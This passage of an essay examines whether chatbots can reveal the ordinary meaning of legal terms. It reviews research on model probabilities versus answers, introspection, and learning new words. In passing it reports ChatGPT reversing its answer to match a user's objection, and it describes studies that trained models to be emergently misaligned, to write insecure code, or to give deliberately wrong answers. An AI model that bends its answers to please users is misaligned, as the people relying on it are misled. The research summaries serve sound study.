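To test how steady those answers are, Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's question about the trampoline. They report in The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?* that they got the same answer he did, that installing a trampoline can be landscaping. When they told ChatGPT that this was incorrect and asked again, the answer was that landscaping "typically does not" include installing one. Usage hadn't changed in the meantime, so the answer seems to have shifted to match their objection. Still,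 the two answers are compatible, because landscaping can include things that it typically doesn't.

They also put the question to ChatGPT 100 times without arguing. It answered yes 68 times, said 14 times that the job could be landscaping under certain conditions, and gave 18 answers that the blog post describes as essentially "no". The article, as Waldon and colleagues quote it, labels those 18 more mildly as "Could be, but not the traditional sense of 'landscaping'". So most of the 100 answers fit the single view that the trampoline job is an unusual but possible case of landscaping. The variation matters more for someone who asks only once, as Newsom did in *Snell*, because they could get any of the three answers.

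Lee and Egbert reject Newsom's comparison of such variation to the differences among people. They argue that each chatbot runs on one model trained on one set of data, so a hundred answers are still "the opinion of the one" and not "data from the many". If a chatbot answers yes 68 times out of 100, it doesn't follow that 68 percent of Americans would say yes. The proportions might match, but somebody would have to ask Americans to find out.

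### What rare mentions can show

Lee and Egbert argue that even if the text is representative and the chatbot reports it accurately, the question in *Snell* remains unanswered, because a representative sample only ensures that the usage is the public's. One would still need to know whether the public uses "landscaping" for work that is practical and has nothing to do with plants. To find out, they searched a collection of texts. One search, described in Reason's *Corpus Linguistics, LLM AIs, and the Future of Ordinary Meaning*, checked whether people commonly use the word when they talk about installing in-ground trampolines. That is the right sort of question, but the answer is easy to misread.

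People mostly write about what is unusual or interesting. They mention black sheep more often than white ones, partly because of the idiom and partly because readers already assume that a sheep is white. Researchers call this gap between the world and what people write about it reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text and in the output of a program that extracts general facts from writing. The program extracted the fact that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. The web text also contained "murdered" over four times as often as "hugged".

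They explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Where pencils are usually yellow, people say "a blue pencil" but seldom "a yellow pencil". Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that pretrained models judged the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned things better than raw counts did, but tended to overestimate very rare things.

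The same problem arises when the question is about a word. Suppose we have a collection of texts in which people describe jobs around the house, and we can count how often they call each job "landscaping". The figures below are invented.

| Job | Times people describe it | Times they call it "landscaping" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting shrubs | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Building a retaining wall | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
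| Repairing a roof | 40,000 | 40 | 0.1% |
| Sinking a trampoline into a yard | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Fitting a satellite dish | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Sinking a trampoline into a yard accounts for only 15 of the 23,055 uses of "landscaping" in this table, or about one in 1,500. The count is low because hardly anyone does this job, and that rarity is not evidence about what "landscaping" means. Judged by counts alone, repairing a roof would be a better example of landscaping than sinking a trampoline. But the share of each job's descriptions that use the word shows that people apply it to trampolines as readily as to retaining walls.

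A model's string probabilities can mislead in the same way. Waldon and colleagues imagine a model that gives a very low probability to "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" but answers yes when asked whether the word "landscaping" fits. They think the low probability suggests that it fits badly. But in the invented collection, a well-trained model should give trampolines a low probability after "landscaping work such as", even though people who describe the job often call it landscaping. Waldon and colleagues partly deal with this in a footnote, which says the probability must be low compared with those of activities of similar frequency. In the table, that means comparing trampolines with satellite dishes, and 15 against 0 is evidence that the word fits trampolines better.

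Even if only one of the 50 descriptions used "landscaping", that would not show that installing a trampoline isn't landscaping. A writer who has said "we sank a trampoline into the lawn" has already described the job and gains little by adding a vaguer word. People usually call an ambulance an ambulance, but it is still a vehicle. The omission wouldn't show that the job is landscaping either. It would be more useful to find sentences that indicate whether the writer counts the job as landscaping. A company that advertises "landscaping, including sunken trampolines" does, while "landscaping and trampoline installation" hints that the job is something else. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for similar clues about the world. If someone writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", readers can tell that dropped glasses often do break.

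Counting examples of usage works better when a word has two senses and the question is which one people usually intend. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a man with a handgun locked in his glove compartment "carries a firearm". Mouritsen describes a later study in which he and Lee examined 271 examples from news websites of "carry" used with words for guns. In 104, a person had the gun on their body, and in five it was in a vehicle. This is good evidence of what people usually mean by the phrase. But Mouritsen calls frequency only one candidate for what makes a meaning ordinary, and it helps less when the question is whether a word whose sense isn't in doubt covers an unusual case.

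For those cases, some linguists would look for the features that typical examples share instead of counting examples. Gries, Slocum and Tobia, in *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning*, propose a method of this kind, and Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, develops it using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the other words they appear with. Gries says that the method can even handle words that did not exist when the texts were collected. This is the best case for inferring meaning from usage, because an item's rarity no longer counts against it. Snell dug up a yard, drained it and built retaining walls, as landscapers typically do, but his purpose was to let children bounce on a trampoline, which is not typical of landscaping. The texts can show how common each feature is, but someone still has to decide how much each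 one matters.

### The choices behind an empirical answer

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that the search for ordinary meaning requires decisions like this throughout. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model might one day predict people's views of a word very well, but someone would still have to choose how much context to give it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on firing people because of their sex protects gay and transgender workers. The majority and the dissenters all appealed to the ordinary meaning of the same words but reached opposite conclusions, in part because they disagreed about whether attitudes in 1964 were relevant, a question no survey or chatbot could have settled.

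Someone also has to choose the prompt and a standard for checking the answers. The law professors Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried various prompts on GPT and kept one whose answers came close to the results of Kevin Tobia's survey about vehicles. Pruss and Allen argue that Engel and McAdams chose the right answers first and then designed the questions to reproduce them. That is a bit harsh, since people often adjust instruments to known standards. But an instrument adjusted on one case should also work on others, and Lee and Egbert point out that nobody has shown that this prompt works for any word besides "vehicle".

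Lee and Egbert believe that ordinary meaning is a fact, that corpus linguistics can discover it, and that a chatbot can't because it offers opinions instead of data. Pruss and Allen agree about chatbots but deny that there is any such fact to discover. Judges who favour this approach say they want to know how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the law. No one can survey a hypothetical person, and calling a reading reasonable is partly a value judgment.

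This seems to go too far. A judge could say, "By ordinary I mean what most adults in Alabama would accept", and the question would then be factual, even though the definition was a choice. Pruss and Allen do show that the choice has to come first, and that calling the result empirical can hide that choice.

Newsom hoped that printing the question and the answer would leave judges less room to choose, which Waldon and colleagues list as a myth. They admit that a judge can also choose among dictionaries and collections of text. But a chatbot's answer also depends on hidden instructions from the company, which can change at any time, and sometimes on the user's earlier conversations. Readers can check a judge's dictionary definition in the same edition, but if they type the judge's question into ChatGPT a year later, they are using a different program. Courts could fix much of this by using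 a model whose developers have published its parameters and by recording every setting, though they would still have to decide what to ask.

They would also have to settle what they mean by "ordinary". As Mouritsen notes, courts have used it to mean a word's most common meaning, its natural meaning, or just a possible meaning. ChatGPT's answer that installing a trampoline "can be considered" part of landscaping is enough for Snell if a possible meaning will do, but it is almost no help if the judge wants the most common one.

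## Comparing a model's probabilities with its answers

When Judge Newsom asked Claude a second time to define "physically restrained", it gave a different definition, and he wondered whether its answers accurately conveyed its predictions about how people use the phrase. He couldn't check, because the companies behind the leading chatbots mostly don't release the underlying probabilities. But some developers publish their models' parameters, so a researcher can read the probabilities such a model assigns to strings, ask it about the same strings, and check whether its answers match the probabilities.

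Researchers have compared models' probabilities with their answers many times since 2023, mostly to study grammar and next-word prediction. Only a few have tested word meaning, so the results apply only indirectly to a word like "landscaping".

### One preference, measured two ways

The method uses two strings that differ in one place, such as "The landscaping included a new trampoline" and "The landscaping included a new mailbox". The researcher first compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two strings, then asks the model which one it favours.

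A researcher can compare the two sentences without asking the model by subtracting the log probability of the second from that of the first. The result depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and is positive if the first sentence is more probable, negative if the second is, and zero if they are equally probable. These sentences are identical up to the last word, so only the probabilities the model gives "trampoline" and "mailbox" at that point affect the result.

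To measure it by asking, the researcher puts both sentences into a question, such as "Which sentence makes better use of the word 'landscaping', 1 or 2?" The model assigns probabilities to "1" and "2" as the start of its reply, and the researcher takes the difference between their logarithms in the same way. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the researcher asks again with the sentences swapped and averages the results.

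The figures below are invented. A positive difference favours the trampoline.

| Measurement | Trampoline | Mailbox | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word after "The landscaping included a new" | .0004 | .0012 | −1.10 |
| Answer when the trampoline sentence comes first | .70 | .30 | +0.85 |
| Answer when the mailbox sentence comes first | .45 | .55 | −0.20 |
| Average of the two answers | | | +0.32 |

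This model favours the mailbox by three to one in its probabilities but slightly favours the trampoline in its answers. A researcher who had asked only once, with the mailbox first, would have thought the two measures agreed. The sizes of −1.10 and +0.32 aren't comparable, because the first comes from a choice among all the words in the language and the second from a choice between two replies. Researchers instead check whether the signs match and, over hundreds of pairs, whether large differences on one measure go with large differences on the other.

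The disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong. The model's answer may misdescribe what it learned about "landscaping", or people may write about new mailboxes more often than new trampolines, in which case the first row has little to do with "landscaping".

### The first comparison

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two measures on four tasks. In one, the model had to predict the last word of a sentence, such as "wings" in "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". In the task closest to word meaning, it had to choose the more plausible of two endings, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", for 395 such pairs. The other two tasks were about grammar and used pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model judged the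 sentences one at a time in one task, and saw both and chose the better one in the other.

They tested three small Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. They put each question in three forms: a short question, an instruction that first told the model it was a helpful writing assistant, and a longer question that separated the sentence from the space for the answer.

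The models' probabilities nearly always did better than their answers. The two also matched less closely the further a question was from plain next-word prediction. Showing the models both sentences at once improved their answers about grammar, at least for models that did better than guessing. There were a few exceptions to the general pattern. For example, the GPT-3.5 models did relatively well on the archer task when given the longer question.

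Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about language is not good evidence that it hasn't learned the pattern. They suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, linguists' terms for what speakers know and what they manage to do on a given occasion. This is mainly a warning against underrating models. It gives no reason to reject a good answer, though it does mean that an answer isn't a direct measure of the probabilities.

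They also point out that OpenAI stopped letting users get arbitrary word probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Someone who asks a closed chatbot about a word can usually see only its answers.

### Why some models do badly when asked

Answering a question about language is harder for a model than using language. To answer "What word is most likely to come next?", a model has to interpret the question, predict the next word of a sentence quoted inside it, and then give that prediction elsewhere in the text. Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands. Young children, for example, may fail a test because they don't understand what the experimenter wants.

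Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that the added demands of answering a question would hurt weaker models most. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' probabilities were generally more accurate than their answers, on both word prediction and grammar, but the gap tended to shrink as the models got larger. When they followed one model through its training, its predictions of the next word stopped improving early, while its answers about the next word kept getting better. Small models' difficulty with answering questions therefore probably explains part of what Hu and Levy found. In two of the families, though, models of every size did little better than guessing when asked about grammar.

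These were all base models, which Lupyan thinks can't judge grammar explicitly without fine-tuning. In his preliminary tests, they could write an implausible sentence, such as one about a barking cat, but struggled to write one that was ungrammatical or truly meaningless.

The evidence supports a weaker version of this. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues tested base models and their post-trained versions on BLiMP, a standard set of 67,000 English sentence pairs like "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". They asked the models about each sentence separately and checked which one made "Yes" more likely. The base version of Llama 3 picked the right sentence 73.6 percent of the time, where guessing would get 50 percent. Post-training raised this to 88.9 percent, while accuracy from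 comparing the probabilities of the sentences themselves fell slightly, from 79.6 to 77.1 percent. This pattern fits Lupyan's suggestion, but the base version of Qwen2 already scored 89.0 percent when asked, and its post-trained version did a little worse.

### Twenty-one models on grammar

The most thorough comparison is Song, Mahowald and Hu's *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models, both base and post-trained, from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their 1,048 sentence pairs came partly from BLiMP and partly from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They used eight questions, some about which sentence was grammatical or acceptable and others about the model itself, such as "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?"

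Every model did better than chance by both methods, and most were quite accurate, but the two methods were often wrong on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between the methods with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Discounting chance agreement makes a big difference when both methods are usually right. Suppose that each method picks the grammatical sentence in 360 of 400 pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would still agree on about 328 pairs. If they agree on 346, that is 18 more than chance would give, out of a possible 72 more, so kappa is 18 ÷ 72, or 0.25. Each method in this example makes 40 mistakes, and they share only 13 of them. Song and colleagues also found a kappa of about 0.25, across models and questions.

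A gap between a model's probabilities and its answers does not mean that the answers are wrong. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured by probability, but models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked. So when a large model's answer and its probabilities favour different sentences, the answer is more likely to be right.

Ide and colleagues found something similar in English, where asking worked better than plain string probability for five of their six models, but in Chinese the reverse was true for five of the six. They also tried a third method, which measures the probability of a short text made up of a statement that a sentence is grammatically acceptable, followed by the sentence. This method and asking did well on different kinds of grammar, and combining them worked better than either alone. With the two combined, Qwen2 did slightly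 better on BLiMP than the majority vote of 20 people.

If a large model's answers about grammar are more accurate than its own string probabilities, that is useful to someone who just wants a correct answer, but it gives little support to the argument from scale. The model may be drawing on explanations of grammar in its training text rather than on the usage it learned, or it may be drawing on learned usage in a way that string probabilities don't capture. The accuracy figures can't show which.

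### Testing for privileged self-access

A test for privileged self-access has to compare a model with a near-identical one, because similar models give similar answers. If a woman predicts her own restaurant orders better than a stranger's, that may only be because their tastes differ. A better test is whether she predicts her own orders better than those of an identical twin who likes the same food.

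Song and colleagues ran this test by calculating how well each model's answers correlated with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. For the twins, they used versions of OLMo, which its developers had trained several times on the same data in different orders.

Song and colleagues concentrated on 294 sentence pairs that produced some disagreement, because pairs that every model gets right can't reveal self-access. Models' answers fit the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of very different ones, so the answers contained information about language. But a model's answers did not fit its own probabilities noticeably better than those of similar models. Among the OLMo models, the average correlation between one model's answers and another's probabilities was about .145, and the average correlation with its own was about .134. On the full set of pairs,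 the figures were .362 and .363. The largest models, examined separately, also showed no sign of self-access.

Grammar judgments might be unusually hard for models to report, so the second experiment used simple word prediction. The models saw the start of a sentence and two possible last words that were about equally common in English. One item began "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing", with the choices "marriage" and "fielder". The experiment used 1,000 items from Wikipedia and 1,000 from news stories that appeared after most of the models finished training. Nearly all the models got nearly all of these right by both methods.

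That success creates a problem for the test, because a model's answers and probabilities can match simply by both being right. The test therefore also included 1,000 nonsense sentences and 1,000 strings of random words, where neither ending is correct. A model still gives one ending a higher probability, and a model with access to its own probabilities could still report which one. But the models' answers were more or less random. On all four sets of items, their answers fitted their own probabilities no better than the similarity between the models would predict.

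This is a null result, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. Other researchers had reported that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but only after extra training to do so. Most of the grammar questions also asked about English, not about the model, and there is no obvious reason why a model would use its own probabilities to judge whether a sentence is good English. Three of the eight questions did ask what the model would produce, but the main analysis averages over all eight, which could hide a small effect in those three.

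Later research used different tests. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters insert a representation of a concept into a model and check whether its reports about itself change. The paper concludes that current models have a limited form of introspective awareness, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best among those tested. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this design tests something only the model has access to, but argues that the conclusion is too strong. It also re-examines another group of tests, in which models seemed to classify their own internal states. The correct labels could be predicted from the text the models were reading, and when the researchers removed that clue, the models did little better than chance.

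Nobody has yet shown that a model without special training can report how it handles the word "landscaping" when predicting text. This is quite different from noticing a planted idea, which models may sometimes be able to do.

### What string probability leaves mixed together

These tests all treat string probability as the record of what a model has learned, but the record is imperfect because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to language. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) separate two influences on string probability. One is whether the sentence is grammatical, and the other is how likely anyone is to want to say such a thing, which they call the probability of its message.

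"Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not. But people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia", so a model might reasonably give the second sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

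The solution is to compare sentences with the same message. On Hu and colleagues' account, the log probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the log probability of its message. For an ungrammatical version of the sentence, it is roughly that quantity minus a penalty for the error. Subtracting one from the other removes the message's contribution and leaves the penalty. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" therefore make a good pair, unlike the Cordelia sentences.

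They tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English tests, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 percent of the matched pairs. The researchers then broke up the pairs and tried to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by probability alone. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would rank above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No model scored above 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and how common the words were.

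*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of overlap, questioning whether differences in probability specifically indicate grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues' account seems to explain the overlap well, but it means that the method's reliability depends on how closely the sentences are matched.

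That is a serious problem for word meaning. With grammar, a researcher can keep the message fixed and change only the form. The trampoline and mailbox sentences must have different messages, because the question is which thing "landscaping" covers. Subtracting one sentence's probability from the other's therefore doesn't remove the effect of the message.

A researcher could try to correct for this by looking at the same two words in a sentence that doesn't mention landscaping. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after "The job included a new" the model gives "trampoline" a probability of .0001 and "mailbox" a probability of .0010. Changing "job" to "landscaping" then makes "trampoline" four times as probable (.0004) and "mailbox" only 1.2 times as probable (.0012). On this corrected measure the model favours the trampoline, as it did when asked, and the disagreement disappears. But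 the researcher chose "job" for the comparison, and "delivery" or "renovation" might have given a different result.

Even a corrected string probability sometimes can't distinguish between two meanings. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) gives the example of a pronoun that could refer to either John or Bill. The word "he" has the same probability whichever man it refers to, so the researchers had to ask the model. Words with two senses raise the same difficulty, since "He lost his toboggan" has one probability whether he lost a sled or a cap. Courts often have to decide between two readings of the same words. To use a model for this, they would need to ask it a question or add text that fits only one reading, such as "and his ears got cold".

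### Tests closer to word meaning

The few tests that concern meaning give mixed results. Kauf and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested whether models could tell plausible events from implausible ones. String probabilities distinguished the two consistently across models, though not as well as people's judgments did. The models' answers were "hit-or-miss", and most ways of asking gave results no better than chance for most models. A question that worked for one family of models could fail for another. Post-training sometimes made the probabilities a worse guide to plausibility.

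Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, studied the relation between a whole and its parts, which is important to the meaning of many nouns. They used pairs of sentences such as "The wheel is a part of the car" and "The car is a part of the wheel". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain a difference in the probabilities a model gives them. Measuring a model's probabilities and asking it directly could give different results. Post-trained models were also much better at listing the parts of a thing than at judging, when asked, whether one thing was part of another. A model could therefore list a car's parts well and still misjudge a particular item, much as a chatbot might define "landscaping" well but misjudge whether a trampoline counts.

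Typicality is even more relevant to whether a skateboard is a vehicle. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested it in Italian by comparing sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". For each category, one sentence used the example people thought of most readily and the other used the one they thought of least readily. The models often gave a higher probability to the sentence with the more typical example, but did so less reliably for categories where people had given many examples. The researchers used the probabilities to predict what people had said, not what the models would say when asked.

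Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied Hu and Levy's method to words that form a scale, such as "good" and "excellent" or "warm" and "hot". People who hear that a film is good often conclude that it isn't excellent. Cho tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters on 60 such pairs, with 100 sentences for each pair. The correlation between the models' probabilities and their answers was mostly between .10 and .25, and the answers usually scored higher.

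There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, the sentence that counted as correct always contained an extra word, as in "The movie is not excellent", and extra words tend to lower a sentence's probability. Second, in the task where models chose between two sentences, the examples list that sentence first, and Cho counted a preference for "1" as correct. A model biased towards the first option would have scored very well, a problem that swapping the order is meant to prevent. The low correlation itself is probably not a result of Cho's design, since *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between the probabilities of sentences with "if" and models' ratings of them.

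The strongest results in favour of asking models directly come from *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), which tested models on how stress changes the meaning of sentences with words like "only", "too" and "usually". Suppose a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. Then "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is true, but "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" may not be, since the pub might serve food there too. The paper tested 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters on 282 such pairs, with the stress marked by capitals, bold, italics and so on.

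Every model's probabilities did better than chance. As in the earlier work, small models' answers were less accurate than their probabilities. But several larger models did better when they saw both sentences and had to choose, some by a wide margin. The best, a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, got 95.3 percent of the pairs right.

Pasternak suggests that models seldom put a word in capitals or bold without a reason, so both sentences in a pair are improbable and comparing their probabilities is unreliable. A question avoids this problem because it already contains the marked words, so the model doesn't have to produce them. If this explanation is right, stranger markings should reduce accuracy more for probabilities than for answers. When Pasternak surrounded the stressed words with random symbols, accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell more when comparing probabilities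 than when asking the model to choose between the two sentences.

Pasternak interprets string probability as a test of something like a model's production of language, and asking the model questions as a test of something like its comprehension. If this is right, the two results can differ without either being a distorted version of the other. This is probably the best defence of a chatbot whose answers don't match its string probabilities, because the answers could still draw on learned usage. The interpretation remains a hypothesis, and Pasternak leaves open whether models use their own predictions when they answer.

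It also covers less than a judge would need. These models had to choose the sentence that suited a situation, which requires applying "only" correctly but not explaining what it means. A definition is harder to check this way because it can be worded in many ways, so there is no single string probability to compare it with.

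## Training a model on examples and asking for the rule

Researchers can make up a label, train a model on examples that use the label but never describe it, and then ask the model what the label stands for. Since no description of the label exists, the model can't answer correctly by copying one.

Training a model on examples and then asking for the rule is the strongest design for testing whether a model can turn learned usage into a true statement, because the experimenter knows which examples the model saw. The prompt that asks for the rule must not contain those examples, or the model could work out its answer by rereading them. Researchers also have to measure how often the model would be right by chance, since a model that tends to answer "seven" will sometimes appear to have learned a rule about seven.

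A correct answer would not show privileged self-access, because a second model trained on the same examples should give the same answer. But a judge doesn't need it. The argument from scale requires only that a model can infer an accurate description of a word's use from many examples. Researchers call the general ability inductive out-of-context reasoning, which *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) defines as inferring common patterns from observations in the training data.

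### A hidden city and nineteen functions

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements of distance, such as that "City 50337", their label for Paris, is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No single statement is enough to identify the city, because many places are the same distance from Sydney, and the researchers used only distances from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They replaced the names of five cities with labels, wrote about 5,000 statements for each, and trained ten copies of the model. When they asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56 percent of the time.

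Their second task is closer to a rule of language. The model was trained to predict the results of short computer programs that applied a function with a nonsense name, such as "rkadzu", to a number. One function divides by three and rounds down, so an input of 19 gave 6. The model learned 19 functions like this, and its training included no questions about what any of them did. When the researchers then asked for definitions, it could give most of the simple ones, such as "add 14", but struggled with functions that both multiply and add. To account for lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often it answered "add 14" when asked about the other functions.

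GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated patterns.

These results show that a model can state a pattern that nobody stated to it. But the model had already learned a great deal about Paris, so identifying City 50337 as Paris was like learning a new synonym. It had also encountered the phrase "add 14" before. Both tasks are easier than defining a word that has no ready equivalent.

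### Describing a trained habit

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risk-seeking decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another of their examples, in which a model trained on insecure code could state that its code was insecure.

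Training a model to choose risky options might also make it more likely to produce the word "risk", which would be a simpler explanation for the lottery answer. A follow-up by Plunkett and colleagues makes this harder to believe. They trained two OpenAI models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each attribute of the options. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A general drift towards certain words couldn't produce the right numbers. If a model could do this for "landscaping", it could tell a judge how much weight it gives the purpose of a job relative to the digging and the drainage.

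In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes a model broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions rated themselves. This is weaker evidence, because a model that has become generally nasty might also say nasty things about itself.

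According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models' self-descriptions, of the kind Betley and colleagues found, are unreliable unless the models have been trained to give them. The paper therefore provides that training, and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) similarly trains a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict specific properties of their own responses, a narrower task than describing a habit. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and it was asked what the second character of its response would be, the right answer was "u". At first, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 70B predicted its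 own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8 percent of the time. This is decent evidence of privileged self-access, though Song and colleagues object that it appeared only after training for the purpose.

The ability was limited. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time. The training did not consistently improve results on other tests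 of self-knowledge, except one that closely resembled the training task.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its short answer internally and then reading off a feature, such as the second letter. It couldn't do that for a whole film review. The method is even less suited to defining "landscaping", since a definition has to sum up how the word is used in thousands of possible sentences. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly distinguishes reproducing one output from describing a tendency across a family of questions, and finds that deployed models describe themselves in generic terms.

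### Teaching a model a new word

In the experiments closest to word meaning, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025) taught seven invented words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. For each word, they added a new token whose embedding, a list of numbers, was initially copied from an unrelated word's. Training changed only the new token's embedding and left the rest of the model fixed, so it could not have shifted the model's vocabulary in general.

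One of the words, which the researchers wrote as "~wrong", meant that the answer should be wrong. The model saw only a new token, not this spelling. The training data was 700 ordinary questions, each followed by "Give me a ~wrong answer" and paired with wrong answers that a stronger model had written. Gemma's own normal answers were examples of what to avoid. The other six words called for a long answer, a short one, a single sentence, flattery, a refusal, or the word "like" as often as possible.

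They first used 100 new questions to check that Gemma had learned to follow the words. Each word's score measures how far it moved Gemma's answers from their normal average toward the average of the training answers. Normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to about 22 would score 50 percent. The seven words averaged 92 percent.

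Then they asked Gemma what the words meant, a question that appeared in no training example. It gave sensible answers for "~wrong", including "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers checked such answers with what they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the new word with Gemma's description and measured whether the description had the same effect. For example, if "brief" is a good synonym for a word that shortens answers, asking for a brief answer should also shorten them.

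They tested one-word synonyms and longer descriptions this way. For each longer description, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condense the answers into one instruction.

| What the new word called for | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| A short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
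| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| "Like" as often as possible | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| A refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Plug-in evaluation measures a description's effect on a model, and even an impressive long description can have the right effect without being accurate. In an early experiment, Gemma described the single-sentence word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on models but makes no sense to people, so it would be no use to a judge.

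The description of "~wrong" has a similar problem. It scored 127 percent, better than the word itself. But it is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes, whereas the training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gibberish presumably scores well because it is hardly ever a correct answer.

The test can also reject a good synonym. Gemma's first suggestion for the long-answer word was "detailed", which most people would accept. But asking Gemma for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter, probably because its normal answers were already nearly 800 words long.

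The "like" word is the clearest case of a model using a pattern that it couldn't describe. Asked for synonyms, Gemma listed "solitary", "isolated", "lone", "single" and "alone", then continued, "Okay, so, like, I'm trying to explain why I'm, like, responding this way". It didn't mention in any of its twelve printed replies that the word called for more "like". The condensed instruction does mention this, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the habit in Gemma's replies. Some of the credit for the long descriptions therefore belongs to Gemini.

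Those five synonyms probably came from the embedding of "single", which the researchers had used as the starting point for the "like" word. They started the short-answer word from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". Training had changed the new words' effects, but Gemma still gave synonyms of the words they started from.

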